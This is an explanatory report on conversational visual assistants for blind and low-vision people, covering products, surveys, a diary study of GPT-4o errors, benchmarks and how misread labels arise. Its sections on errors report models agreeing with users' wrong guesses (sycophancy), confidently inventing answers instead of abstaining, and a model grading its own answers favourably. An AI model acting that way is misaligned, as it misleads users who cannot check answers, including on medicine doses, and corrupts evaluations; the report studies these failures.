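# Conversational AI Assistants for Blind and Low-Vision People: Evidence of Use and Causes of Error

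## What are visual assistants, and what do blind people use them for?

A visual assistant is an AI application that receives images or live video and answers questions about them in conversation. For example, a blind person can point a phone at an envelope, hear a description, and then ask who sent it. Other users wear glasses with a built-in camera and ask their questions aloud. These applications mainly serve blind and low-vision people, meaning those who have no sight, can perceive only light, or see too little for everyday visual tasks even with prescription glasses.

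Conversational visual assistants rely on a multimodal model, which is a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that takes images or video as well as text. Blind people had phones that read print aloud long before such models existed, but in 2023 software began to accept any question about a picture, asked in ordinary language, and answer in fluent sentences. This fluency also makes errors hard to notice, because a wrong answer sounds just like a right one and the listener usually cannot look at the object to check.

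### Before language models

The basic tool is still the screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a computer or phone screen or sends it to a braille display. Apple and Google include screen readers, called VoiceOver and TalkBack, on their phones. Because a screen reader needs text, it can do little with a photograph that has no written description, or "alt text". *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that pictures on social media often lack one. Screen readers also can't read a paper letter or identify a tin of tomatoes.

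Text recognition software fills part of that gap by converting a photo of print into digital text, which the phone then reads aloud. Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI works this way, and its users pick a "channel" for each task. According to Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, the app can read short text aloud as soon as it appears in front of the camera, guide the user by sound to fit a whole page into the picture, and scan barcodes to identify products.

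Blind people turned to other people for the many questions that don't involve print. VizWiz, a research app from 2010, let a user take a photo, record a spoken question and get a written answer from online workers. People used it to identify colours, find objects and get advice on clothes, as well as to read. Each request consisted of one photo and one question, a format that Xie and colleagues consider poorly suited to anything complex.

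Remote sighted assistance replaced the photo with a video call. Be My Eyes connects blind users with untrained sighted volunteers, and Aira connects them with trained professional interpreters. According to Hadley, an American organisation that teaches people with vision loss, people typically ask volunteers to help them find a can of tomato soup, tell shampoo from conditioner, or check that they are at the right airport gate. The helper on a video call can also work with the user toward a goal. One woman told Xie and colleagues how she set her thermostat with a volunteer, who read off 69, asked what she wanted, and watched her turn the dial until it showed 71.

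Software first described whole scenes through automatic captions, one short sentence per photo. Microsoft still called the scene channel in Seeing AI "experimental" when it released the app for the iPhone (*Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*). It later announced a version that let users explore photos by touch, tapping a picture to hear which objects it contained and where they were in relation to each other. The captions gave little detail. One woman with low vision contrasted Facebook's automatic descriptions, such as "picture of five people", with newer ones that mentioned a skier on a mountain and a ski lift nearby. Users could not ask for more information than the caption contained.

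Be My Eyes then worked with OpenAI to have blind people test the original GPT-4, which it calls its first collaboration on accessible AI models. It released its own visual assistant, Be My AI, on September 25, 2023. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Be My AI as the first publicly available system of this type designed specifically for people with visual impairments.

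### One exchange, step by step

In one example that Xie and colleagues collected from social media, a user who was cooking sent Be My AI a photo of eggs in a frying pan.

The user takes the photo with the phone's rear camera, and the app turns on the flash if the room is dark. It then sends the picture to OpenAI, whose model produces the answer. The app cannot provide an answer without an internet connection, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*.

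A language model computes with numbers, so the system must first convert a picture into numbers. Usually, an image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its colours, edges and shapes. The language model receives these vectors alongside the vectors for words. Many systems shrink large photos before encoding them, which can make fine print unreadable while larger objects, such as a pan or a stove, stay clear.

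The model then writes a description, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the picture, any instructions from the app's maker, and the text of the conversation so far. Training on huge numbers of texts and images shapes those probabilities, so the description depends partly on what is in this pan and partly on what is usually in frying pans. Be My AI displays the description only once it is complete, so that a screen reader can read it in one go, but this means users wait longer before they hear anything.

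The first description of the eggs was accurate and thorough, covering their condition and surroundings. But the user wanted to know whether there were any eggshells in the pan, so they asked a follow-up question.

The model itself has no memory of earlier turns, so each follow-up request contains the photo, the conversation so far and the new question. A follow-up question alone doesn't give the model a new view of the pan. If a bit of shell is hidden under the egg white, rewording the question won't reveal it, and the user has to add another photo, which Be My AI allows within the same chat. Because the model's earlier answers are also part of the input, an invented detail in the first description can carry over into later ones.

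With live video, the user keeps the camera running and talks while the app sends sound and a series of frames to the model, which answers in speech. Google added this to its Gemini apps on iPhone and Android in May 2025 (MacRumors, 2025). The main benefit for blind people is help with aiming the camera, because the software can give directions while the phone moves. Eight of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed had trouble lining up the camera, and Be My AI could detect a bad photo but couldn't help them fix it. One woman got a message saying that her picture was blurry and that she should fit the label into it, but the message didn't explain how.

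An assistant that receives a stream of frames can still miss objects, though. In *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close*, an Android user who posts as SeasonKing (2025) describes sweeping a phone quickly around a room in May 2025 and asking Gemini whether it had detected an earbuds case. It had not, and after several rounds of questions it found the case only when the phone was pointed straight at it from close up. This is one person's test of a model now well out of date, but the problem is general, because an object that crosses the view in a fraction of a second may appear in one blurred frame or in none.

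### Five terms

Be My AI once reported an object behind a woman. She checked and found nothing there, and a sighted person who looked at the picture for her found nothing either. This was a hallucination, a statement in an answer that nothing in the image supports.

An answer is grounded if it depends on what the camera or another sensor recorded, rather than on what is usually true. If a user photographs a green banana and asks its colour, an assistant that answers "yellow" is relying on what bananas are normally like. The same answer would be correct for a ripe banana, but it would still be ungrounded if the model would have given it whatever the photo showed. An assistant's correct answers about ordinary things are therefore weak evidence that it will be right about unusual ones.

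Some questions are unanswerable, meaning that the image does not contain enough information to answer them. For example, a photo of the front of a tin does not show an expiry date printed on the base. The assistant should abstain, which means saying that it cannot give the requested information, and preferably ask the user to turn the tin over. Be My Eyes tells users that Be My AI will ask for another picture when the first is out of focus, off centre or otherwise lacks the information they need.

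Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. For example, someone holding regular coffee might ask, "This is the decaf, isn't it?" and the assistant might answer yes. Blind people often have a guess already, from touch or from remembering where they put things, and they naturally ask the assistant to confirm it, which is the kind of question a sycophantic model handles worst.

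### The main products at the end of 2026

Be My AI still works mainly from single photos. It runs on OpenAI's GPT inside the Be My Eyes app for iOS, Android and Windows, according to Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, which doesn't specify the model version. On Windows, it can also describe the screen, an image file or a webcam picture. Users can call a sighted volunteer from the chat. Be My Eyes lists no support for video or wearable devices on its help pages, and it tells people not to use the tool for medicines and doses or for sensitive personal and financial information. In August 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) reported more than 1 million blind and low-vision users and 10 million volunteers across its whole service, including human calls. Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* reports that about 16,000 new users join each month and that the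 foundation is meant to keep the AI tools free.

Seeing AI began as a set of separate recognisers and has become more conversational. According to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android*, users can ask for a much longer description of a photo, or scan a document and ask questions about it, such as the price of one item on a receipt. They can also ask questions about photos, a feature that was available only in English at launch, according to the release notes in the App Store's *Seeing AI* listing. Gizmodo's *Seeing AI* dates the last update to January 5, 2026.

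Aira's business relies on human interpreters, but the company is also helping to build an automated one. *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) reported the pilot's announcement at Google's 2025 developer conference. The pilot used Project Astra, a research prototype that describes what is in view as the camera moves. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* offered testers early access "with live, professional, human oversight", so a person could step in when the software went wrong.

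On October 1, 2026, Google released Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live (Gemini's spoken conversation feature) for blind and low-vision users. A year earlier, Gemini Live had gained a function that highlights objects on the phone's screen, which doesn't help someone who cannot see the screen. Guided Vision instead gives spoken directions such as "pan right", "tilt down" and "step back". Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, lists reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud, matching clothes and describing an unfamiliar room among its uses. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) reports that it runs on Android 9 or newer and that Google's launch post does not mention the iPhone. Google says that Aira spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data to help train the feature and that more than 1,000 of Aira's testers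 tried it. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, reports that Google moved Gemini Live to the Gemini 3.8 Live family of models two weeks before it released Guided Vision.

Guided Vision can describe an unfamiliar room, but Google warns users not to rely on it for navigation or obstacle detection, or as a replacement for a white cane or other mobility aid. InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026) relays this warning from The Verge, along with a comparison to VoiceOver Live Recognition, which Apple has added to the iPhone and its Vision Pro headset.

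ChatGPT accepts photos, and its voice mode can take live video from the phone's camera, although OpenAI did not build ChatGPT as an accessibility product. heise online's *Google Gemini Live* describes Gemini Live and ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode as roughly equivalent.

Camera glasses free the hand that would hold a phone, which matters to people whose other hand holds a cane or a guide dog's harness. Meta sells such glasses with its own AI assistant under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Since March 2026, wearers can also use voice commands to call trusted friends, family groups and company service centres through Be My Eyes (2026). The American Council of the Blind helps to distribute the glasses to legally blind US veterans, runs demonstrations, and holds support sessions funded by a grant from Meta, according to its *Meta AI Glasses and ACB*. Smaller developers also build apps for the glasses.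 *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes one called ScribeMe, which has thousands of users across 140 countries and gave the developer's blind 16-year-old sister a running commentary on the animals during a safari in Kenya.

### What 290 users report

The best figures on use come from the American Foundation for the Blind. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States between July 1 and October 15, 2025, online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Of the participants, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, including 368 who were blind or had low vision, and 665 had none. All of them already used AI at least occasionally, 72% held a bachelor's degree or higher, and 84% had a job.

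*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a supplement on assistive technology, followed in August. It analysed the 622 participants who used AI to turn pictures into text or descriptions. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, which is 79% of all the blind and low-vision participants. The survey left out people who don't use AI, so the 79% cannot be applied to blind Americans as a whole. It also includes people who used apps that only read print aloud, as well as those who used conversational assistants, and the results are not broken down by product or model.

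Reading text was the most common use, reported by 93% of the 290 blind and low-vision users. Most also had AI describe photos (78%), describe scenes (78%), and give details of objects, such as what is in a can (76%). Only 39% used it for videos, about the same share as among sighted users. The two groups differed more in how often they used AI descriptions. Among blind and low-vision users, 51% used them at least once a day and another 36% weekly, while only 9% of sighted users used them daily.

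Opinions of accuracy were favourable on the whole. Of all 622 users, 8% rated the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate; 4% were unsure. Hanuschock and Silverman give no separate ratings for the 290, but they do compare users with and without disabilities:

| Rating | All users (622) | Users with disabilities (458) | Users without disabilities (164) |
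|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely accurate | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Mostly accurate | 57% | 59% | 52% |
| Somewhat accurate | 29% | 27% | 36% |

Blind people make up well over half of the middle column, so the higher ratings come from the group less able to check accuracy. The ratings may reflect gratitude for access they did not have before, more practice in taking usable photos, or errors that nobody noticed. The survey cannot separate these explanations. A panel of 32 experts whom the same foundation consulted in 2025 had predicted that AI picture descriptions could contain mistakes that are not obvious to users, and a rating of perceived accuracy leaves out those mistakes.

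However, blind and low-vision users reported harm more often than sighted users did. Sixty-one of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21%) said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 14 of 168 sighted users with other disabilities (8%) and 15 of 164 sighted users without disabilities (9%). Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users cannot check an answer by looking and because some use the tools when more is at stake, as with the tax form and medicine label two participants described. Frequency of use must also explain part of the gap, since people who ask every day have many more chances to meet a harmful error than people who ask once a month. The 21% therefore does not measure how often answers are wrong.

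Participants also suggested changes, most often better ways of taking the picture. One totally blind person asked for directions, such as to move the camera left or right, and for a flashlight that turns on automatically. Others wanted support for more barcodes from discount stores, tutorials, stronger privacy, or fewer hallucinations. Guided Vision, a year later, provides almost exactly the camera directions requested.

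### Fourteen early users of Be My AI

Interviews show some of the variety that percentages for "reading text" or "describing scenes" leave out. Xie and colleagues interviewed ten blind people and four with low vision, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and other participants. All had used Be My AI for at least two months. The app ran on GPT-4, and the sample descriptions the researchers gathered from social media date from September 2023 to March 2024. Its specific failures may well have disappeared since then, but the list of things people wanted from it is probably less dated.

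At home, five of the 14 people used the app to learn the keypads of appliances. For a microwave, it gave the number of rows and columns and then listed the buttons in order. Dials were harder because the setting changes as the hand turns, and six people found the app inadequate for washers or thermostats. In the kitchen, people used it to tell similar cans apart and read out cooking times. It told one woman about an allergy emblem on a package, which text-only software could have missed. One man typed that he had chicken, pasta sauce and onion, and the app gave him a recipe.

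Participants asked about the style of their clothes as well as the colour. One asked whether a turquoise top was too summery for the fall. The app suggested toning it down with a cardigan or chunky boots, so she photographed a pair of grayish taupe ankle boots and got a favourable answer. Another participant came to prefer the AI for matching ties after a volunteer who hadn't mentioned being colour-blind told him the wrong colour. Others did not want style advice from AI, including one who said, "I'm not gonna trust AI with my fashion yet."

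People also asked about theatres, room layouts, street scenes and holiday decorations. They liked hearing about things a relative would not think to mention, like a picture frame on a wall. Three had used the app to find something they had dropped. They listened for where it fell, aimed the camera there, and got an answer such as a hair tie in the upper right-hand corner of the carpet picture. They then had to work out where that was on the floor. Two used the app to read airport signs, one of them to get from Gate 12 to Gate 13. Nobody treated it as a substitute for orientation and mobility skills, the methods blind people are trained to use for travel, including the white cane, guide dog, hearing and memorised landmarks. One woman remarked that a warning of stairs ahead did not include how far away they were or whether they went up or down.

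Blind people also use visual assistants for social purposes. Seven participants had the app describe pictures on social media, and one of them had been shy about posting her own until she could find out what was in them. Parents checked what their children were wearing. One woman checked that the price tags were off her Christmas presents before she wrapped them. Another said her sighted friends now sent her photos more freely because they no longer felt they had to describe them perfectly.

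Eleven of the 14 people used follow-up questions, often because the first description didn't tell them what they wanted to know. One man complained that the app tends to give general descriptions and "doesn't know what to focus on." A woman looking for a particular office photographed the door in front of her and got the description "wall with door", without the office number.

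## How often are the answers wrong in everyday use?

Follow-up questions are also the most likely to get wrong answers. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people each used an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. More than nine in ten of the assistant's first descriptions contained no hallucination, but it said something false in reply to over a fifth of the follow-up questions it could have answered from the photo. This is probably the most detailed count of errors in daily life so far, though the model is now two years old.

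### The Cornell diary study

The Cornell University researchers recruited participants through the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, a San Francisco nonprofit. Thirteen participants were blind and seven had low vision. They were aged 19 to 75, and all but two lived in the United States. Everyone had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before.

Researchers cannot collect usage data from commercial apps, so the team built VisionPal, an iPhone app modelled on Seeing AI. Participants took a photo, got a description, and could then ask questions in a chat. Afterwards they filled in a short survey about where they were, what they had wanted to know, how satisfied they were with the information, and how much they trusted it. The researchers suggested at least one entry a day and warned participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

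The team limited the first description to one sentence to see what people would ask next, and instructed GPT-4o to leave out anything obvious to a blind person. Participants asked 626 questions across 375 of the 551 entries. A Paralympic athlete used the app on a treadmill to check that her guide dog was still close by. A man who was packing to move asked where a particular delivery box was. The participant who asked the most questions worked in an art studio and wanted to know how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person.

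Three researchers then compared the app's output with the photos. They gave a description 3 points if it contained no hallucinations, 2 if it contained one, and 1 if it contained more. For each question, they first decided whether the photo held enough evidence for an answer. A photo of a cat, for instance, can show whether the cat is awake but not what emotion it feels. They sorted the replies to answerable questions into seven categories, which distinguish incomplete answers from those that mix true and false statements. The three coded two participants' diaries together and divided up the rest, and one reviewed all the codes. This helps consistency, but it doesn't show how often coders working independently would have disagreed.

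### What the app got right and wrong

Of the first descriptions, 505 (91.8%) had no hallucination, 41 had one and 4 had more than one. In one hallucination, GPT-4o described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

The replies to the 549 answerable questions were much more mixed:

| Reply | Questions | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partly correct (incomplete, but nothing false) | 35 | 6.4% |
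| Partly incorrect (true and false statements) | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.7% |
| Unrelated reply that ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| No reply because of a technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

The incorrect and partly incorrect replies add up to 122 false answers, or 22.2% of all questions. Excluding the 81 questions that got no answer, 26.1% of the 468 answers were false. The second figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have just heard.

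The more questions a user asks, the more likely a conversation is to include a false answer. If every question had a 22.2% chance of a false answer and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false answer would be about 39% after two questions (1 − 0.778²) and about 53% after three. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one blurred photo can cause several false answers and one false answer can lead to another. If errors cluster in this way, fewer conversations will contain an error than this calculation predicts, but those that do will tend to contain several.

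The 22.2% also leaves out the 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable. They don't report how GPT-4o replied to these, although one would expect a model to make something up when a question lacks enough evidence. GPT-4o would have answered 19.5% of all 626 questions falsely if it abstained on all 77, and 31.8% if it invented an answer to each.

Accuracy depended heavily on what people asked about. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give different measures for different types of question, so the last column of this table is not uniform:

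| Type of question | Number | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and graphics | 156 | What do the signs say? | 41.0% correct or partly correct, 34.6% false or partly false |
| Identifying something | 121 | What kind of keyboard is it? | 57.9% correct |
| Checking a guess | 104 | Is there orange juice? | 68.3% correct |
| Visual features | 86 | What colour is the shirt? | 77.1% correct |
| General description | 61 | Describe the people in the photo | No separate rate in the text |
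| Location | 21 | In which position is the root beer? | 31.8% false or partly false |

Text questions were the most common, and their answers were wrong twice as often as answers to the other types. By subtraction, the other five types together had 68 false answers to 393 questions, or 17.3%. The errors in text were often small numerical mistakes, such as a wrong cooking time, which a listener is unlikely to notice. Location questions had a similar error rate, but 21 questions are too few to measure it well.

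### Why did follow-up answers do worse?

Part of the gap comes from how the two results were scored. A description got full marks if it contained nothing false, even if it left out what the user wanted, while an answer counted as correct only if it was complete. It is fairer to compare the shares that contained nothing false, which were 91.8% of descriptions and 73.9% of answers given. This gap of about 18 points is still large, but it is about half the gap between 91.8% and 56.6%.

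The model also chooses what to mention in a one-sentence description, while the user chooses the subject of a follow-up question. The model can limit its description to large, obvious things, but participants usually asked follow-up questions because they wanted small print or a detail that did not stand out. Even a model that was equally careful in both situations would make more mistakes when answering follow-up questions.

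Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues put more weight on how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind of answer they preferred. The researchers argue that raters like answers that sound helpful and dislike "I am unsure", so the training favours plausible guesses over admitting uncertainty. They add that blind people, who would suffer most from such guesses, have little say in how models are trained or evaluated.

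This may well be right, but the study can't test it because the researchers had only one finished model. A test would compare answers to the same photos and questions from a model before and after this training, or from two copies of a model whose raters had rewarded different things. GPT-4o did tend to abstain when text looked private but give a confident-sounding answer when text was unreadable, which fits the argument. The large differences between types of question are harder to explain this way. A general preference for plausible answers doesn't by itself predict that a model will do far better on the colour of a shirt than on the text of a label, whereas the difficulty of reading small or blurred print does.

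Conversation length can't explain much of this result, although the researchers also connect it to earlier findings that models become less reliable as conversations get longer. The average conversation contained only 1.7 questions, and one participant held 35 conversations of one question each.

Another possible cause is poor grounding. *CDH-Bench* (2026) measures this by comparing models' scores on items that agree with common sense and items that contradict it, for example in the number of things shown. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 93% on the ordinary items and 64% on the contradictory ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% on the ordinary items and 90% on the contradictory ones. On multiple-choice questions, both models did worse on the contradictory items, Gemini by 7 points and GPT-5.4 by 36. This kind of error therefore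 persists in some 2026 models but has nearly disappeared from others. Nobody has measured how many of the false answers in the Cornell diaries came from it.

### Participants were mostly satisfied

Participants rated 446 of the entries. Average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5, where 4 meant "somewhat satisfied", and average trust was 3.76, where 4 meant "trustworthy". Half the entries got the top mark for satisfaction. Only 26 (6%) got one of the two lowest marks for trust.

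These ratings are high for an app that gave false answers to more than a fifth of answerable questions. One reason is that each rating covers a whole entry, and in about a third of entries the participant asked nothing and heard only a description, which was usually accurate. The other reason is that people only mark down the errors they discover. According to the researchers, low trust ratings typically came from participants who had acted on the answer straight away or asked a sighted person. One man asked whether his cheese had any blue mould, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend with him could see it. If he had been alone, he might have given the same answer a good rating.

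The same group had earlier run a similar diary study with an app based on Microsoft's image captioning models, which predate current multimodal models. Users were less than satisfied, rating their satisfaction 2.76 out of 5. Their trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.07 in the new study when converted to the same scale. Of the 316 captions, 101 (32%) got the top score for accuracy, compared with 91.8% of GPT-4o's descriptions.

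That is a big improvement, although the scoring also changed. The earlier study gave its top score to captions that matched how a person would describe the scene, while the new one required only that the description contain no hallucination. Some of the rise therefore reflects an easier standard, but users' ratings rose too. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that older captioning models did worse because they learned from far less data, and because their developers scored them on how closely they matched an "ideal" caption, which discouraged detail.

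### How far the figures reach

All 20 participants were experienced users, who probably take better photos and ask clearer questions than beginners. They knew researchers would read their entries, which may have kept them from using the app in some situations. Two-thirds of use was in homes, after adjusting for how much each person used the app. Very few entries came from shops or clinics, so the study shows little about accuracy there. The diaries ran through the American holiday season, when some participants were travelling.

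Six participants asked half of all the questions, and entries per person ranged from 5 to 62. If every question were independent, the margin of error around the 22.2% would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is greater because so many questions came from so few people.

The paper also has some counting errors. The discussion section lists 331 correct answers and the results section lists 311, but only 311 fits the total of 549. The number of descriptions without hallucinations is 505 in one place and 501 in another. The table of entries per participant adds up to 441 complete entries, not 446. A rate of 31.8% is impossible with 21 location questions but matches 7 out of 22. None of these errors would change the main results by more than about four percentage points.

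A larger limitation is that the study tested one version of one model with a very short prompt. Be My AI or Seeing AI may have done better or worse at the time because their makers add their own instructions.

### Twelve open models on blind people's photos and videos

Benchmarks are less realistic than diary studies, but they put the same questions to many models. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 106 people with visual impairments, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would do so. Their most common complaint was inaccuracy, and they often added that they struggled to check whether an answer was right. They also mentioned messy handwriting, Braille, currency and pictures from their own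 cultures.

The team, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, then tested 12 models on five tasks. All 12 were open models, which anyone can download, and were small enough to run at moderate cost. None was the model used in Be My AI or Gemini, so the scores do not apply to those products.

Photos and questions from users of VizWiz, the 2010 research app, have become a standard test because the photos have everyday faults, such as blur and bad framing. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that 27% of the 20,523 training questions and 32% of the 4,319 validation questions can't be answered from the photo. In the Cornell study, the share was only 12%. Participants there had practice with such apps, and before asking anything they heard a description, which may have warned them when a photo was useless.

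The benchmark's other main source was ORBIT, a set of short videos that blind and low-vision people filmed of their own belongings. These were the lowest and highest scores among the models that took each test:

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about VizWiz photos, in English | 40.2% | 75.6% |
| The same kind of questions in 34 other languages | 16.9% | 44.9% |
| Recognising everyday objects in video | 52.2% | 69.8% |
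| Recognising assistive objects in video | 20.8% | 44.2% |
| Questions about an object's colour, shape or number in video | 56.0% | 78.2% |
| Questions about where things are in video | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| Questions that the video cannot answer | 7.7% | 17.7% |

The two best scores in English were 75.6% for PaliGemma and 72.2% for MiniCPM-V-2.6, but they should be given less weight because both models had VizWiz questions in their training data. The best score from a model without such training was 65.1%.

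PaliGemma also had the worst result in other languages, at 16.9%. Some models lost marks for replying in English to questions in other languages, rather than for misunderstanding the picture. The team had also translated the questions by machine, and people who checked a sample in seven languages found mistakes in 257 of 1,540 questions and answers, often involving brand names. However, an error rate of about one in six is too low to explain a fall of nearly 60 points, and even the most consistent model, Qwen2-VL, lost 17. A blind person who asked one of these models a question in Greek or Bengali could expect a considerably worse answer than an English speaker with the same photo.

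Descriptions showed a similar weakness. Four of the nine models scored clearly lower on 324 VizWiz photos with content specific to one of 60 cultures than on ordinary photos. The team also read 100 captions from each of the two best models and found that about a third were accurate but generic. In one example from the paper, the caption for a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane on it described an elegant coin with a bird in flight. Counting hallucinations would miss this problem because such captions contain nothing false.

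Only one of the eight models tested on Braille could read it. Karamolegkou and colleagues turned English sentences into pictures of Braille, distorted them to imitate bad photos, and asked the models for the text. They scored each model out of 100 by how closely its wording matched the original. Qwen2-VL scored 73.8, and none of the others reached 10. The team then trained one of the low-scoring models, Llama 3.2, on pictures of Braille, and its score rose from 8.5 to as much as 86.4. Most of the improvement came within the first 30,000 examples, so the model was evidently capable of learning Braille but had not been trained on enough of it. These were computer-made images, though, and raised dots on real paper or on a lift button may be harder to read.

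Assistive objects, such as white canes and Braille displays, are rare in ordinary training data, which may also explain why models did so badly on them. One model misidentified a liquid level indicator, which alerts a blind person when a cup is nearly full, as a measuring cup.

The models did worst on the 294 questions that the researchers had written to be unanswerable. A typical one asked what was written on a parcel when the video didn't contain enough information to tell. The models should have abstained, but one answered "Amazon". Every model responded correctly to less than a fifth of these questions. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate, all the models improved, but most still got no more than half of the questions right. Two improved dramatically, but they also gave that reply to questions they could have answered.

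This supports one part of the Cornell group's argument, that models guess when they should abstain, and shows that GPT-4o is not the only model that does this. It doesn't show that training on human preferences causes the guessing. It also suggests that the 77 unanswerable questions missing from the Cornell results could have produced many false answers, although GPT-4o may have handled them better than these smaller models.

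### What tests from 2026 add

No diary study of this kind seems to have appeared yet for a model released in 2026. The nearest thing is a small comparison in *Audo-Sight* (2026), which took place in a web app session rather than over two weeks of daily life. Eight legally blind people typed questions to GPT-5 and to the researchers' own system without knowing which was which. They said they would rather have a fast system that corrects itself than a slow one that is more accurate at first. The researchers also noted that some advice depended on sight, such as an instruction to follow signs.

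*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses video. It includes 530 videos that blind people had posted on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Bilibili and Douyin, and 231 that trained annotators filmed in imitation of them. On questions about what the videos showed, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8, GPT-4o 56.6 and the best open model 39.5. GPT-5 was only about six points ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score equals its percentage of correct answers in the Cornell study, but this is a coincidence, since the two tests have different questions and different scoring.

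Even that lead is uncertain, because GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge answers meant for blind people. The researchers had another model insert one fault into a good answer, such as a contradiction or a missing hazard, and asked each judge to pick the type of fault from a list of 12. The best judge, GPT-5.4, picked the right type in 52.6% of cases, even though it could choose two each time. Naming a fault is harder than noticing that an answer is wrong, so this doesn't mean that half of all grades are mistaken. GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs, which is a more serious concern for *VIABench*. If GPT-5 has a similar bias, its true lead over GPT-4o is smaller than six points and may not exist.

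Newer models do not do better on every visual skill. *VB* (2026) tests whether a model can judge what is and isn't visible in an image, a skill it needs to recognise an unanswerable question. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top scores, 0.728 and 0.727 out of 1, while GPT-5 scored 0.625. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of the 300 main items, compared with 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark isn't specific to blind people's photos, which are often blurred or badly framed. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the Cornell error rates have fallen steadily with each new model.

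*Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answer about a VizWiz photo depends on the right part of the picture. It covers only small open models from 2025. The researchers' program divides a photo into regions, hides different combinations of them, and records how much the answer changes each time. The regions that affect the answer most form an area P, which the researchers compare with the area G that people marked as containing the evidence. The score is the area P and G share divided by the total area they cover, |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

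The best scores were 0.45 for Google's Gemma 3 and 0.43 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, even though the models often answered correctly. Azim and colleagues don't conclude that some of the correct answers were ungrounded, although the scores alone would suggest it. Their method relies on separate software to divide up the photo, and when that software cuts an object badly, the score drops even if the model used the right evidence.

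## How well do assistants read labels, letters, forms and manuals?

Reading is the most common use of AI picture descriptions, and it had the highest error rate in the Cornell diaries. Participants asked GPT-4o 156 answerable questions about text and graphics. The app answered 118 of them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues judged 64 of those answers correct or partly correct, while the other 54 (46%) contained false information. The app declined another 28 questions, mostly because it treated the text as private. By elimination, it ignored or failed to process the remaining 10.

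The mistakes often involved doses (such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg), oven temperatures, cooking times, portion sizes or addresses. GPT-4o still sounded confident when the print was unreadable. One participant got the wrong aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding.

### How "100 mg" can become "200 mg"

Classical text recognition, the technology in the original Seeing AI, finds the print in a photo and converts its shapes into characters, with little or no knowledge of what words a label is likely to contain. When the print is unclear, it often produces something that is obviously not a word. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in September and October 2023, mainly about apps of this kind, for *Misfitting With AI*. One was used to hearing web addresses that ended in "dot corn", because the software misread the "m" in "com" as "rn". Another heard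 "Heetos" and knew it meant Cheetos.

A multimodal model also relies on which words usually go together. Suppose a blind parent photographs a bottle of children's chewable ibuprofen, labelled 100 mg, and asks how strong the tablets are. The answer could go wrong like this:

1. The label curves away from the camera and the phone moves slightly. The first digit of "100" covers only a few pixels, or fewer still if the system shrinks the photo.
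2. The image encoder turns that part of the photo into a vector that would fit a blurred 1 or a blurred 2.
3. The larger word "ibuprofen" is clear. In the texts the model learned from, "200 mg" often follows that word, because it is a common strength for adult tablets.
4. As a result, "200" comes out as more probable than "100".

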